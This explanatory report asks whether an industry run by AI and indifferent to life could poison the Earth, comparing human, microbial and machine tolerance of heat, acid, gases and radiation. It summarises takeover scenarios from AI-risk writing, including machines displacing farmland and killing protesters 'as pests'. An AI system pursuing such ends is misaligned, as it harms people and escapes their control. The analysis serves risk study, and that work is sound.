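# Industrial byproducts and environmental conditions that machines tolerate but life does not

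## The question and the ideas it rests on

Industry alters the air, water, soil and temperature around it. Living things can withstand only some of these changes, and many machines can withstand more. Steel pipes can carry acid that would kill fish, and rovers operate on Mars, where no animal could breathe. People have run industry so far, and their own physical needs have put some limit on the changes they allow. Researchers who study AI risk have asked what would happen if machines took over the mines, factories and power plants and could run them without people.

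Iron Mountain, in northern California, shows the difference in tolerance within a single valley. Companies mined copper, zinc, gold and pyrite (an iron sulfide) there from about 1890 into the 1960s. The digging fractured the mountain and exposed sulfide minerals to air and rain. They react to form sulfuric acid, which leaches copper, cadmium and zinc from the rock. At its worst, this acid mine drainage carried as much as six tons of metals a day into the Sacramento River, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Climate Adaptation Profile* of the site, and it caused more than 30 large fish kills up to the 1980s. *Iron Mountain Mine General*, from the US ocean and weather agency NOAA, reports the "virtual elimination of aquatic life" in stretches of three creeks that feed the river.

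Much the same water now runs through two pipelines from the old workings to a plant that has neutralised it since 1994. The US Geological Survey's *Pipe Scale Studies At Iron Mountain Mines* gives the water's pH as about 2.5 in one pipeline and about 1.0 in the other (pure water has a pH of 7, and each step down means ten times the acidity). The water kills fish but does little damage to the pipes, which are made of polyethylene and stainless steel. A crust forms only in the less acidic pipeline, where microbes oxidise the dissolved iron and it settles on the pipe wall. Crews have to clean it out every two to four years.

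The question is how much harm would come to life if the whole planet were in the same position as those creeks, and industry neither depended on organisms nor was meant to kill them.

### Terms

*Machine industry* means mines, power plants, factories and computers that maintain and reproduce themselves without human labour. No such industry exists yet. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* sketches one version, called the "production web", which is a network of automated companies that can run without outside input.

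*Indifferent expansion* is growth of machine industry that gives no weight, for or against, to the survival of organisms. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Giving exactly no weight is a strong assumption, because an industry that gave even slight weight to organisms might behave quite differently wherever sparing them took few resources.

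A *byproduct* is any output of material or energy that is not the goal of production. Examples are acid, fumes, waste heat and tailings, which are the ground rock and process water left after a mill extracts metal from ore. Nearly all the energy that industry uses eventually becomes waste heat. Cleanup also creates byproducts. For example, the treatment plant at Iron Mountain turns acid into a metal-rich sludge, which trucks haul to a landfill in the old open pit.

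A *tolerance range* is the span of a condition (temperature, oxygen, acidity, dose of a poison or of radiation) within which an organism or a machine keeps working. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes an argument that relies mainly on this idea. People need oxygen, liquid water, complex food, air and drink free of many poisons, and tolerable levels of radiation, pressure and temperature. Engineers can already design machines to work under the ocean, in space and on Mars. If an AI system transformed the Earth in ways humanity could not stop or reverse, any one change would be unlikely to be fatal, but there are many conditions to violate and violating one is enough. The paper therefore concludes that people could not survive most possible future states of the Earth, and that a system deployed with no effort at safety would probably bring about one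 of those states.

The argument is weakest in its reliance on "most possible states". *ARCHES* compares an arbitrary AI system to an arbitrary planet, and a planet picked at random would indeed kill its visitors. But industry starts from the Earth as it is and changes particular quantities in particular directions, by amounts that depend on its size and what it makes. The argument shows that there are many ways to fail, but it does not supply the quantities needed to tell whether an industry of a given size would reach any of them. The comparison also somewhat overstates what machines can tolerate, since each machine works only in its own range of conditions, and a submarine and a Mars rover would not last long in each other's place.

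*Enclosure* means controlling conditions inside a casing or building instead of changing the surroundings. It can keep a hazard in, as an acid-proof pipe does, or keep one out, as a spacecraft cabin does. With enclosure, machines that need special air can have it indoors without any change to the atmosphere outside. People can also live in places that would otherwise kill them, if they control the equipment and the power to run it.

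### Routes to harm

An indifferent industry could hurt organisms by releasing byproducts, as the mine did. It could also change the surroundings on purpose to make machines work better, for instance by drying the air to slow rust. And it could take resources that organisms need, such as land, fresh water or sunlight.

Industry can take a resource, release a byproduct, or change conditions on purpose, and oxygen shows how closely these can be related. A furnace takes oxygen from the air and releases carbon dioxide as a byproduct. An industry that stripped oxygen from the air to protect its metal would be changing conditions on purpose. Animals would suffocate if either removed enough oxygen, but the likelihood of each depends on different factors. Byproducts grow with output and shrink with cleaner methods, whereas a deliberate change makes sense only if it costs less than enclosing the metal.

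The question concerns byproducts and deliberate changes to the environment, because both depend on machines tolerating conditions that organisms cannot. Taking resources can harm life without any such difference in tolerance. For example, covering a wheat field with solar panels stops it from producing food, even if the air stays clean.

Published scenarios tend to combine the routes. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans, first by whether anyone intended to kill and then, if so, by whether the intention was held by a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. In their unintentional scenario, robots do nearly all work and buy most of what the economy produces. Covering farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure becomes more profitable than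 farming it, food runs short, and most people die of starvation or other side effects within a few years of the end of agriculture. A single sentence covers pollution, which in some regions rises to levels that are toxic to humans and "of no consequence to machines". Under the division above, most of the deaths in this scenario therefore result from lost farmland and few from byproducts. The machines also kill some people deliberately, putting down violent protesters "as pests", although the scenario is classed as unintentional.

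In passages quoted in the discussion of *My Theory of Change for Working in AI Healthtech*, Critch estimates a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes the Earth to AI and dies out through "pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict, or all three". This is in addition to a 35% chance of extinction from losing control of one of the first very capable systems. The figures are personal judgements, and the 50% is not broken down by cause, so pollution's share is unknown.

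The question excludes deliberate killing. An industry that set out to exterminate people would have faster means than bad air, and its success would depend on weapons and defences and very little on what a lung or a circuit board can tolerate. The question does cover an industry that deliberately dries the air to protect steel, because any deaths would be incidental and the industry would do the same on an uninhabited planet.

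### What holds present industry back

Industry today does a lot of poisoning, but far less than it could. The most obvious reason is that its workers, customers and regulators all breathe the air it pollutes. A smelter that sickens its workers produces less, and a government whose cities become unlivable loses taxpayers and, if it holds elections, gets voted out.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, divide such restraints into explicit ones, like voting and consumer choice, and an implicit one, that economies and states need human labour and thought to function. They regard the implicit restraint as more important and easier to overlook, because nobody has ever seen it absent. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even the cruellest regimes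 of the past depended on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs.

Iron Mountain is a fair test of the restraints, and it shows that they work slowly. USGS dates the first documented fish kills to 1899. Fumes from ore roasting and smelting then stripped the land of vegetation for more than 14 kilometres to the south. The present plant began treating the acid 95 years after those first fish kills and three decades after mining had stopped. By then the city of Redding was drawing its drinking water from the river downstream, and the federal clean-up programme Superfund had power over past owners. One of them agreed to pay in a settlement that the *Iron Mountain Mine Case Study* (2006) describes as among the programme's largest with a single private party. The collection and treatment system now handles 97% of the metal in surface water leaving the site.

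Sharing the same air or river protects people much less when those harmed have little influence over those who cause the damage. In February 2025, a dam holding acidic waste collapsed at a copper mine in Zambia. Some 50 million litres of acid, dissolved solids and heavy metals ran into a stream that feeds the Kafue River, according to investigators cited in Africanews' *Acid Spill Devastates Zambia's Kafue River* (2025). Signs of pollution appeared at least 100 kilometres downstream. Human Rights Watch's *Zambia Acid Spill Jeopardizes Residents' Health* (2025) lists dead fish, burned maize and groundnuts, and dead livestock. Local farmers bore the losses, while the mine belonged to a subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned company.

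Once production no longer involves people, it immediately stops needing a healthy workforce. Human customers lose their influence more gradually, as machine-run firms come to trade mainly with one another. That influence might last a long time if people kept their wealth by owning capital or receiving state payments, a case that Kulveit and colleagues also consider.

It is harder to predict whether the law would still limit pollution. Automation would not repeal clean-air laws, but it may weaken the motive to enforce them, because a state that lives on taxes from AI has less reason to listen to citizens whose work it does not need. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, supports this argument by citing Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that live on oil and where most citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both have spent oil money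 on public jobs and subsidies for their citizens, which suggests that a government can go on looking after people whose labour brings in little of its revenue. However, these governments still need their citizens as soldiers, police and clerks, and a state served by machines would not. The loss of legal restraint is therefore a serious possibility, but it does not follow from automation alone.

Damage to the machines themselves would remain a full restraint. Pipes clog, metal corrodes, and in 2018 a wildfire at Iron Mountain destroyed power lines and stretches of plastic pipe. Machine industry would have reason to prevent whatever shortened the life of its equipment, but organisms would benefit only where their tolerance ranges overlap with those of the machines.

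### Degrees of damage

"Destroying life" can mean several things, and each requires different evidence. *Human extinction* means no people remain anywhere, even in sealed shelters. *Loss of complex life* means animals, plants and other large many-celled organisms die out while microbes survive. *Sterilisation* means nothing on the planet reproduces any longer, not even bacteria in deep rock.

Writers on AI more often distinguish between milder outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates literal extinction from the collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, both of which people may survive. Critch and Tsimerman use "omnicide" to cover the death of *almost* all humans, so it too can fall short of extinction.

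Conditions that kill some organisms can be far from lethal to others. The creeks below Iron Mountain lost nearly all their aquatic life in places, yet microbes flourish in a pipe full of the same kind of water. Even a sound argument that industry would make the Earth unfit for people is therefore little evidence that it would do the same for insects, and almost none for bacteria. The order of the damage could also vary. A community with power and sealed buildings could outlast the forests around it, but failed harvests could starve people who had neither while the forests still stood.

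### Baseline quantities

Critch's production-web story lists atmospheric oxygen, along with farmland and drinking water, among the things that machines might exhaust. *The Mass of the Atmosphere* (Trenberth and Smith, 2005) puts the atmosphere's total mass at 5.148 × 10¹⁸ kilograms. The Scripps O2 Program's *Frequently Asked Questions* uses a reference value of 3.706 × 10¹⁹ moles for atmospheric oxygen, which at 32 grams a mole is about 1.19 × 10¹⁸ kilograms, or 23% of the atmosphere by mass. All the fossil fuel burned from the start of the industrial era to 2005 used up roughly 0.1% of that oxygen. On these figures, oxygen would be by far the hardest of those resources to deplete.

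Sunlight sets the scale for heat. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024), a study of how long life on land can last, takes the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere as S = 1,361 watts per square metre and the share reflected back to space as a = 0.29. The Earth intercepts light as a disc but has the surface of a sphere, which is four times larger, so the average absorbed is

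(1 − a) × S / 4 = 0.71 × 1,361 / 4 ≈ 242 watts per square metre.

This comes to about 123,000 terawatts (a terawatt is 10¹² watts) over the Earth's surface of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres. *Comprehending environmental and economic sustainability* (2010) gives 120,000 terawatts, using slightly more rounded inputs.

Human energy use is tiny compared with the sunlight Earth absorbs. World energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). That is an average of about 19 terawatts, or about one part in 6,400 of the absorbed sunlight. Human energy use is much larger relative to the chemical energy that plants store, which is about 90 terawatts, according to figures gathered in Halloy's *The Physics of Sustainability* (2025). Farming and forestry already take almost 10 of those terawatts. An industry ten times the present size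 would use about twice the energy that all the world's plants capture, but its heat would still equal less than 0.2% of absorbed sunlight.

The amount of material that people extract is usually estimated at 100 billion tonnes (10¹⁴ kilograms) a year, including crops, timber, fuel, ore, sand and gravel. This is the roughest of these numbers, accurate only to an order of magnitude. It is about one part in 50,000 of the mass of the atmosphere. But mass is a poor guide to harm. Iron Mountain released at most six tons of metals a day, a rate of about 2,000 tonnes a year, or one part in 50 million of what the world extracts. Discharges on that scale repeatedly killed fish in the Sacramento River.

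## What heat, air, poisons and radiation do to organisms and to machines

Whether machines are hardier than organisms depends on the condition, and on which machine and which organism. Approximate limits for eight conditions are:

| Condition | People, animals and crops | Hardiest known microbes | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Young adults start to overheat at 30–31 °C wet-bulb in humid air; US maize yields fall above 29 °C | Growth at 122 °C | Most servers: intake air up to 32–35 °C. Silicon-carbide chips: over a year at 500 °C |
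| Humidity | Damp air stops sweat from cooling the body | Survival of 8 days in a desiccator | Corrosion speeds up above about 50% relative humidity |
| Oxygen | US workplace minimum 19.5% | Many species need none | Electric machines need none; most flames go out near 15% |
| Carbon dioxide | US workplace limit 0.5%, averaged over a shift | Growth in 20% carbon dioxide and 80% hydrogen | Harmless when dry |
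| Acidity | Most fish eggs fail to hatch at pH 5 | Growth near pH 0 | Polyethylene carries water of pH 1; plain steel dissolves |
| Salt | Seawater dehydrates people and kills most crops | Growth in saturated brine | Salt pits steel and can short-circuit boards |
| Toxic metals | About 13 micrograms of copper per litre harms river life | Growth in grams of metal per litre | Little effect on finished machines; traces ruin chips during manufacture |
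| Ionising radiation | About 4 gray kills half of people | Up to 15,000 gray | Ordinary chips: often 50–200 gray. Special cameras: 100,000 gray |

### Heat and humidity

People overheat when they cannot shed the heat their bodies produce, which is about 100 watts for an adult at rest. Once the air is as warm as the skin, at about 35 °C, only evaporating sweat can carry that heat away, and less sweat evaporates in damp air. Wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth in moving air, combines the effects of heat and humidity by showing how far evaporation can cool a wet surface. At a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, sweating cannot bring the skin below 35 °C, so heat builds up in the body until organs fail. Sherwood and Huber proposed six hours at this wet-bulb temperature as the upper limit of human survival, a figure that *Observational and model evidence together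 support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* describes as among the most cited.

According to *Simplicity lacks robustness when projecting heat-health outcomes in a changing climate*, the 35 °C limit assumes an ideal person who is sedentary, unclothed, fully used to heat, of average size and free of any condition that impairs temperature control. Researchers have since put real people in climate chambers and raised the heat or humidity until their core temperature began to climb without levelling off. The review *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance* reports that in some of these experiments, with light activity and ordinary indoor airflow, this happened at a wet-bulb temperature of around 30–31 °C. In the chamber trials in *Heat stress vulnerability and critical environmental limits for older adults*, it consistently happened in milder conditions for older adults than for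 young adults.

Wet-bulb temperature is a poor guide to how much dry heat people can tolerate. Air much hotter than the skin warms the body directly, and people cannot sweat fast enough to compensate, however readily the sweat evaporates. *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity* modelled six hours of minimal daily activity and found that the wet-bulb limit fell from 33.3 °C in warm, humid air to 20.9 °C in the hottest, driest air. Air at 50 °C was unsustainable at any humidity. The model in *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* puts survival limits at 25.8–34.1 °C wet-bulb for young adults and 21.9–33.7 °C for older ones.

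For a lightly dressed, lightly active young adult indoors at 50% humidity, the review *How hot is too hot for people?* gives a limit of 39.5 °C on an ordinary thermometer, which converts to a wet-bulb temperature of about 30.5 °C. Above that limit the body keeps warming, though death may still be hours away. Across a whole population, deaths begin at lower temperatures because the old and ill are more vulnerable. *The existential risk space of climate change* notes that the European heat wave of 2003 and the Russian one of 2010 killed people at wet-bulb temperatures below 28 °C.

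Temperatures that people find merely warm can reduce the yields of some crops, so people can go hungry in a climate their bodies can tolerate. The economists Wolfram Schlenker and Michael Roberts found in 2009 that US maize yields rise with temperature up to 29 °C and soybean yields up to 30 °C, and that both fall steeply above those temperatures. Heat dries out soil and leaves, and at flowering time it can kill pollen. It can also slow or prevent germination and reduce cows' milk production, according to *Heat Stress Response to National-Committed Emission Reductions under the Paris Agreement*.

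Some microbes live far beyond these limits. *Methanopyrus kandleri*, which biologists first collected from a volcanic vent 2,000 metres down in the Gulf of California, grows at up to 110 °C, and at even higher temperatures under high pressure, according to *Comparative Genomics of Methanopyrus sp. SNP6 and KOL6*. In 2008, Ken Takai and colleagues grew a strain of it at 122 °C, the highest temperature at which any organism has been shown to reproduce. James Lovelock's limit of 47 °C applies to an ocean planet as a whole, not to single species. *Cultivation of Piezotolerant and Piezophilic Hyperthermophiles* describes a microbe, grown at 98 °C, that does best at more than about 500 times normal air pressure, which is found in the deep sea.

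A working chip has much the same difficulty as a human body, because it produces heat and has to pass it to something cooler. Its temperature is roughly

chip temperature = air temperature + power × thermal resistance,

where thermal resistance is the number of degrees by which the chip warms for each watt it gives off. A 500-watt processor with a cooler rated at 0.12 °C per watt runs 60 °C hotter than the air around it. Many processors slow down automatically at about 100 °C, so this one could work at full speed only in air below 40 °C. Manufacturers rate ordinary consumer chips for surroundings of up to 70 °C and many car chips for up to 125 °C, but a densely packed server gets nowhere near those figures.

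Data-centre operators follow guidelines from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. Slides from ASHRAE (2017) list temperature, humidity, dust and corrosive gases as the four things to control in the air entering a server. The guidelines recommend 18–27 °C and allow a wider range that depends on the class of equipment. The allowable maximum is 32 °C for class A1 and 35 °C for class A2, according to Electronics Cooling. TechTarget's *Data center temperature and humidity guidelines* says most data-centre hardware belongs to one of these two classes.

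A typical server's specified limit for air temperature is lower than a young adult's limit at 50% humidity. But the server's limit is meant to protect its reliability and performance. A server that overheats can slow down or, unlike a person, switch off and start again when the air cools.

Machines can also use materials that withstand much more heat. Heat frees electrons in silicon, and the resulting stray currents overwhelm the ones that transistors switch. Silicon carbide holds its electrons more tightly. On Venus, where the surface is at about 465 °C under 92 times the Earth's air pressure, conventional silicon electronics lasted about two hours even inside heavy shelters. NASA's Glenn Research Center has built silicon-carbide chips to work there unprotected. In 2016, NASA ran a 12-transistor circuit for 521 hours in a chamber that reproduced those conditions. NASA's *Integrated Circuits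 to Enable Exploration of the Harshest Environments* describes later tests in which a 175-transistor clock circuit ran for 60 days, until the test had to end because of the chamber's schedule. A 195-transistor memory chip still worked after a year and a half in an oven at 500 °C, and chips of this kind also ran at −190 °C.

No known organism tolerates anything close to that range. But these chips are about as complex as commercial electronics of the 1970s, while a modern AI processor has tens of billions of transistors or more. The tests show that simple control circuits can work in heat that would sterilise the Earth, but not that advanced computing could.

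Humidity affects people mainly through sweating, but it affects machines mainly by forming a film of water on metal, which lets corrosion start. Purafil, which sells air filters, estimates that each 10% rise in relative humidity above 50% worsens copper corrosion by one severity class. For decades, engineers kept server rooms humid because they feared static electricity, until research for ASHRAE showed that much drier air was safe.

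### Oxygen and carbon dioxide

Animals use oxygen to release energy from food, and the brain is among the first organs to fail without it. Air is normally 20.9% oxygen. US workplace rules class anything below 19.5% as oxygen-deficient, which leaves a wide margin of safety, since unacclimatised people lose consciousness at around 10%. The lungs' uptake of oxygen depends on its pressure, so thin mountain air has the same effect as a lower percentage at sea level. The people of La Rinconada, a Peruvian mining town 5,100 metres up, get about as much oxygen in each breath as they would from air with 11% oxygen at the coast.

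Carbon dioxide makes the blood more acidic, and people breathe harder to get rid of it. US rules limit workers' exposure to an average of 5,000 parts per million (0.5%) over an eight-hour shift, about twelve times the present outdoor level. NIOSH, the US agency for research on workplace health, treats 4% as immediately dangerous.

If industry used up oxygen by burning carbon, carbon dioxide would become a problem before the loss of oxygen did. Each molecule of oxygen that burns with carbon yields one of carbon dioxide. Lowering oxygen from 20.9% to 19.5% this way would add about 1.4% carbon dioxide to the air, nearly three times the workplace limit, minus whatever the oceans and rocks absorbed. The loss of oxygen would matter by itself only if something took up oxygen without releasing carbon dioxide, as rusting iron does.

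Many microbes live without oxygen. *Hyperthermophilic methanogenic archaea act as high-pressure CH4 cell factories* describes 80 kinds of methane-producing microbe grown in a mixture of 80% hydrogen and 20% carbon dioxide. Depending on the species, they grow best at temperatures from 15 to 98 °C.

Chips and electric motors do not need oxygen, but anything that burns fuel does. Most flames go out when oxygen falls to about 15%. People can live with that little, which is roughly equivalent to breathing the thin air of Bogotá, but gas turbines and ordinary furnaces would stop. An industry that relied on combustion would therefore fail before the people nearby suffocated, but one that ran on solar or nuclear electricity would not. Carbon dioxide, which makes up most of the gas in NASA's Venus chamber, does little to machines while it stays dry. When it dissolves in water, it forms a weak acid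 that corrodes steel pipelines.

### Acid, salt and metals

Strong acid overwhelms the pumps that keep the inside of a cell close to neutral. Fish in acid water also lose salt from their blood through their gills, and at pH 5 most fish eggs fail to hatch. Yet biologists have isolated a microbe from the Iron Mountain mine that grows near pH 0, in water containing grams of dissolved metal per litre. The mine's polyethylene pipes withstand its acid, but plain steel and concrete would not, so industrial plants that handle acid have to use plastics, special alloys or linings on every surface the liquid touches.

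Dissolved metals harm organisms at very low concentrations. Copper binds to the gills of fish and blocks the channels that take up sodium. A long-used US guideline for rivers with moderately hard water sets the safe level of copper for short exposures at about 13 micrograms per litre. Drinking-water rules allow about 100 times as much. Mercury, lead and cadmium attach to enzymes or replace useful metals such as calcium and zinc. Finished machines have no enzymes to poison, and most of them use copper to carry current.

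Salt can harm both organisms and machines. The body needs more water to excrete the salt in seawater than the seawater supplies, so people who drink it dehydrate. Salty soil keeps most crops from drawing water through their roots, though some microbes grow in saturated brine. In machines, chloride from salt breaks through the thin oxide film that protects stainless steel and pits the metal. Salt dust also absorbs moisture from humid air and forms a conductive film that can short-circuit a board. *General Data Center Environmental Specifications*, from the server manufacturer Supermicro, therefore calls for air free of corrosive and conductive dust.

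Sulfur gases provide one of the clearest cases in which machines are more delicate than people. The standard ISA-71.04, from the International Society of Automation, grades air by how fast it corrodes metal. Technicians hang clean strips of copper and silver in a room for about a month and measure the film that forms, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre):

| Class | Copper film per month | Meaning |
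|---|---|---|
| G1 | under 300 Å | Mild |
| G2 | 300–1,000 Å | Moderate |
| G3 | 1,000–2,000 Å | Harsh |
| GX | 2,000 Å or more | Severe: only specially protected equipment is likely to survive |

The current version also requires the silver film to stay below 200 Å in class G1. According to ASHRAE (2020), equipment should not fail early if both films stay within the G1 limits and temperature and humidity stay within the recommended range. A copper film of 300 Å is about one two-thousandth of the width of a hair.

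Very little gas is enough to exceed these limits. In the standard, class G1 corresponds roughly to less than 3 parts per billion of hydrogen sulfide, which smells of rotten eggs, and class GX to 50 parts per billion or more. NIOSH recommends that workers breathe no more than 10 parts per million, which is 200 times the GX threshold. A server can therefore corrode in air that is within the recommended limit for workers and affects most people only by smelling bad.

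ASHRAE's *Gaseous and particulate contamination limits for data centers* links a rise in server failures to sulfur-bearing gases, which made copper corrosion creep across circuit boards and corroded silver parts. Data centres that are near factories and use outside air for cooling are the most exposed. *Qualitative Study of Cumulative Corrosion Damage* examined equipment from an experimental data centre of this kind, in an industrial area with class G2 air. The usual remedy is to clean the air, and ASHRAE (2009) recommends chemical filters wherever gas levels exceed class G1.

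### Ionising radiation

Radiation dose is measured in gray (Gy), or joules of energy absorbed per kilogram of material. Electronics engineers often use the rad, which is a hundredth of a gray. About 4 Gy kills half of the people who receive it, and about 7 Gy kills half of mice, according to *DNA Protection Protein, a Novel Mechanism of Radiation Tolerance*. The absorbed energy breaks both strands of the DNA in cells, and cells with too many breaks die or can no longer divide.

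Radiation knocks electric charge loose in chips, and some of that charge stays trapped in the insulating layers. As it builds up, transistors leak current or switch at the wrong voltage. A single fast particle can also flip a bit in memory without lasting damage.

Ordinary electronics usually tolerate more radiation than people do. Commercial components typically withstand 50–200 Gy, according to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, put one of Google's AI processors in a proton beam to test whether it could work in orbit. Its memory began to show irregularities at 20 Gy, five times the dose that kills half of people. Everything else worked up to 150 Gy, the highest dose tested.

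Errors occurred at much lower doses than permanent damage. The processor silently corrupted a calculation about once every 0.17 Gy, and the host computer's processor and memory each caused a crash or restart about once every 4 to 4.5 Gy. At those rates, 4 Gy of protons would corrupt about two dozen results and crash the machine about twice. The machine would then restart, but the same dose would kill half of the people exposed to it. Gamma rays seldom flip single bits, so these rates do not apply to a damaged reactor.

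Radiation tolerance varies widely between parts. *Radiation hardness study for the COMET Phase-I electronics* (2019) tested components for a particle-physics experiment. One logic chip stopped working at 400 Gy, while the other parts in its group still worked after at least 1,000 Gy. Wächter, Kasap and colleagues (2022), in *Using Machine Learning for Anomaly Detection on a System-on-Chip under Gamma Radiation*, cite one commercial chip that mostly failed at around 650 Gy and another that survived 20,000 Gy. They also irradiated cheap circuit boards until the boards failed, and showed that software monitoring voltages and temperatures could give advance warning. A machine industry could use such warnings to replace boards before they failed.

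Some bacteria tolerate more radiation than most of this equipment. *Deinococcus radiodurans* and its relatives survive up to 15,000 Gy in a short burst, according to *The diversity and commonalities of the radiation-resistance mechanisms of Deinococcus*. A dose of 10,000 Gy breaks the DNA of *D. radiodurans* in about 100 places. The bacterium can repair this damage because its high manganese content protects its proteins, as *Basal DNA repair machinery is subject to positive selection in ionizing-radiation-resistant bacteria* explains. For *First Isolation and Characterization of Bacteria from the Core's Cooling Pool*, researchers tested 16 strains of less well-known bacteria from the cooling pool of a working reactor. In three of the strains, between 10 and 27% of the cells survived 1,000 Gy.

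Engineers can build equipment that withstands a still higher total dose. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) says that cameras used in removing melted fuel at Fukushima should withstand at least 100,000 Gy, and that some already do. But *Deinococcus* bacteria repair their radiation damage, and can also keep dividing under a steady 60 Gy an hour. Damage accumulates in a camera, so one rated for 100,000 Gy would reach its limit in about ten weeks at that rate.

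### The Fukushima robots

The Fukushima nuclear plant, where reactors melted down in 2011, is the best-known place where machines have worked in radiation that would kill people. In February 2017 its owner, TEPCO, sent a cleaning robot into the chamber around the Unit 2 reactor. After about two hours, the images from its two cameras became noisy and dark, and the operators pulled it out while they could still steer it (Yamaguchi 2017, *Cleaner robot pulled from Fukushima reactor due to radiation*, Associated Press). Accounts of robots "dying" at Fukushima are therefore partly wrong. The robot's design limit was 1,000 sieverts (roughly 1,000 gray for gamma rays). TEPCO had estimated the radiation at 650 sieverts an hour from noise in the camera images, so two hours of exposure seemed to match that limit.

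That estimate was about eight times too high. TEPCO's *Internal Exploration of the Unit 2 Primary Containment Vessel (PCV)* (2017) attributes the error to a wrong brightness setting and to calibration with cobalt, when most of the radiation came from caesium. The corrected figure was about 80 Gy an hour, a rate at which a person would have received 4 Gy in three minutes. Two hours at that rate comes to 160 Gy, less than a fifth of the dose the designers had planned for. If radiation did darken the cameras, they failed at a dose at which ordinary commercial parts typically fail.

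A second, scorpion-shaped robot entered the same reactor a week later and stopped for good when one of its drive belts failed. BloombergNEF wrote at the time that radiation had not yet disabled any robot, and that an earlier one had got stuck in a gap. Rubble and melted metal seem to have stopped the robots at least as often as radiation did.

Later machines have done better, but still with human help. In September 2024, two of the four cameras on a device for picking up melted fuel in Unit 2 failed. TEPCO's *Replacing the Cameras for the Unit 2 Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2024) gives high radiation as a probable cause. The company prepared for workers wearing three layers of rubber gloves to change the cameras by hand through a hatch. Kommersant's *В корпусе третьего реактора «Фукусимы-1» обнаружили трехметровую прожженную дыру* (2026) reports that small drones made 21 flights inside Unit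 3 in March 2026 and found a hole up to three metres wide in the bottom of the reactor vessel. A robotic arm entered Unit 2 that October. Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026) reports that by then, 15 years after the accident, TEPCO had removed about 0.9 grams of melted fuel.

### From one device to a whole industry

The machines at Fukushima could enter places where people could not, but people built them elsewhere and came to repair them. The comparison between organisms and machines usually looks at finished devices like these. A machine industry would also need working mines, refineries, chip factories and power lines. Without enclosure, it could operate only in conditions that suited every one of them:

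industry's range = mine's range ∩ refinery's range ∩ chip factory's range ∩ …

where ∩ means "the conditions common to both". Each essential link can narrow the overall range, and none can widen it.

NASA's silicon-carbide chips show that a machine can require much narrower conditions to make than to operate. In *Venus Surface Environmental Chamber Test of SiC JFET-R Multi-Chip Circuit Board*, Neudeck, Chen and colleagues report building the first board to combine ten of the chips and heating it towards 460 °C. It stopped working at 107 °C. One chip had cracked, mostly along bumps about a thousandth of a millimetre high. The team suspects that the bumps came from traces of photoresist, a light-sensitive coating used in manufacture, and that most of the cracking happened during assembly. So many chips had come out faulty that the team had already cut the board from twelve sensor channels to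 six. A memory chip from an earlier generation, tested separately, worked throughout the 11 days. This showed that the material could withstand Venus conditions, but making a working board from it required cleanliness that the laboratory had not quite achieved.

Advanced chip factories need much cleaner air than data centres. Cleanroom standards limit the number of particles at least half a micrometre across in each cubic metre of air. Data centres should meet Class 8, which allows about 3.5 million, while chip factories keep wafers in Class 5 air, which allows 3,520, or cleaner. The factories also limit copper in their purest water to a few parts per trillion, because stray metal atoms spoil transistors. The US limit for drinking water is more than 100,000 times higher. People could live comfortably in air and water that would ruin the chips. Workers are also among the main sources of dust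 in a cleanroom, so a factory without them would be easier to keep clean.

The industry's narrower range of tolerable conditions would not limit machines immediately. Servers and robots already built could keep working for years after the chip factories stopped, and longer with a stock of spares. A machine industry might also abandon its most delicate manufacturing steps and use older kinds of chip, which have larger features and tolerate more dirt but compute more slowly.

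A healthy adult, like a finished device, depends on systems that can be more fragile. The farms, rivers and soil that feed people have narrower limits than people do in some respects, as maize does for heat. Comparing only a human body with a robot therefore leaves out most of what keeps each of them going.

Enclosures let organisms and machines tolerate a wider range of conditions, but their drawbacks depend on the hazard. On Venus, they add weight to spacecraft. NASA expects a small probe with unsheltered silicon-carbide electronics to weigh a fiftieth of what earlier, sheltered landers did. Protection against radiation can also reduce performance. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) notes that radiation-hardened chips are expensive, slower and several generations behind, and rules them out for affordable AI computing in orbit. Google plans instead to use ordinary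 chips behind shielding equivalent to about 10 millimetres of aluminium.

For heat, physics sets a minimum cost. To keep a room at temperature T(in) when it is hotter outside, at T(out), a cooling machine needs at least

energy used ÷ heat removed = (T(out) − T(in)) ÷ T(in),

with temperatures in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). Keeping servers at 27 °C while the air outside is at 47 °C takes at least 20 ÷ 300, or about 7% of the heat removed. Real cooling machines use a few times that. On the surface of Venus the minimum would be about 146%, so cooling would use more energy than the computers themselves.

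Enclosing the delicate parts of an industry would therefore cost relatively little in a climate hot enough to kill crops and many people. Chip factories and data centres, which most need enclosing, are compact and already have walls, filters and chillers. Mines, power lines and solar farms are too large to enclose, but they consist mostly of steel, glass, aluminium and simple electronics, which tolerate more heat and dirt.

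## Whether machines would gain from dry or oxygen-free air

Damp air slowly corrodes most of the metal in industrial structures that are too large to enclose. An industry run without regard for living things might therefore seem to have a reason to dry the air or remove its oxygen. Whether it would depends on how much metal and electronics would benefit, and on how many resources it would take to protect them equally well in other ways.

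### How air corrodes steel

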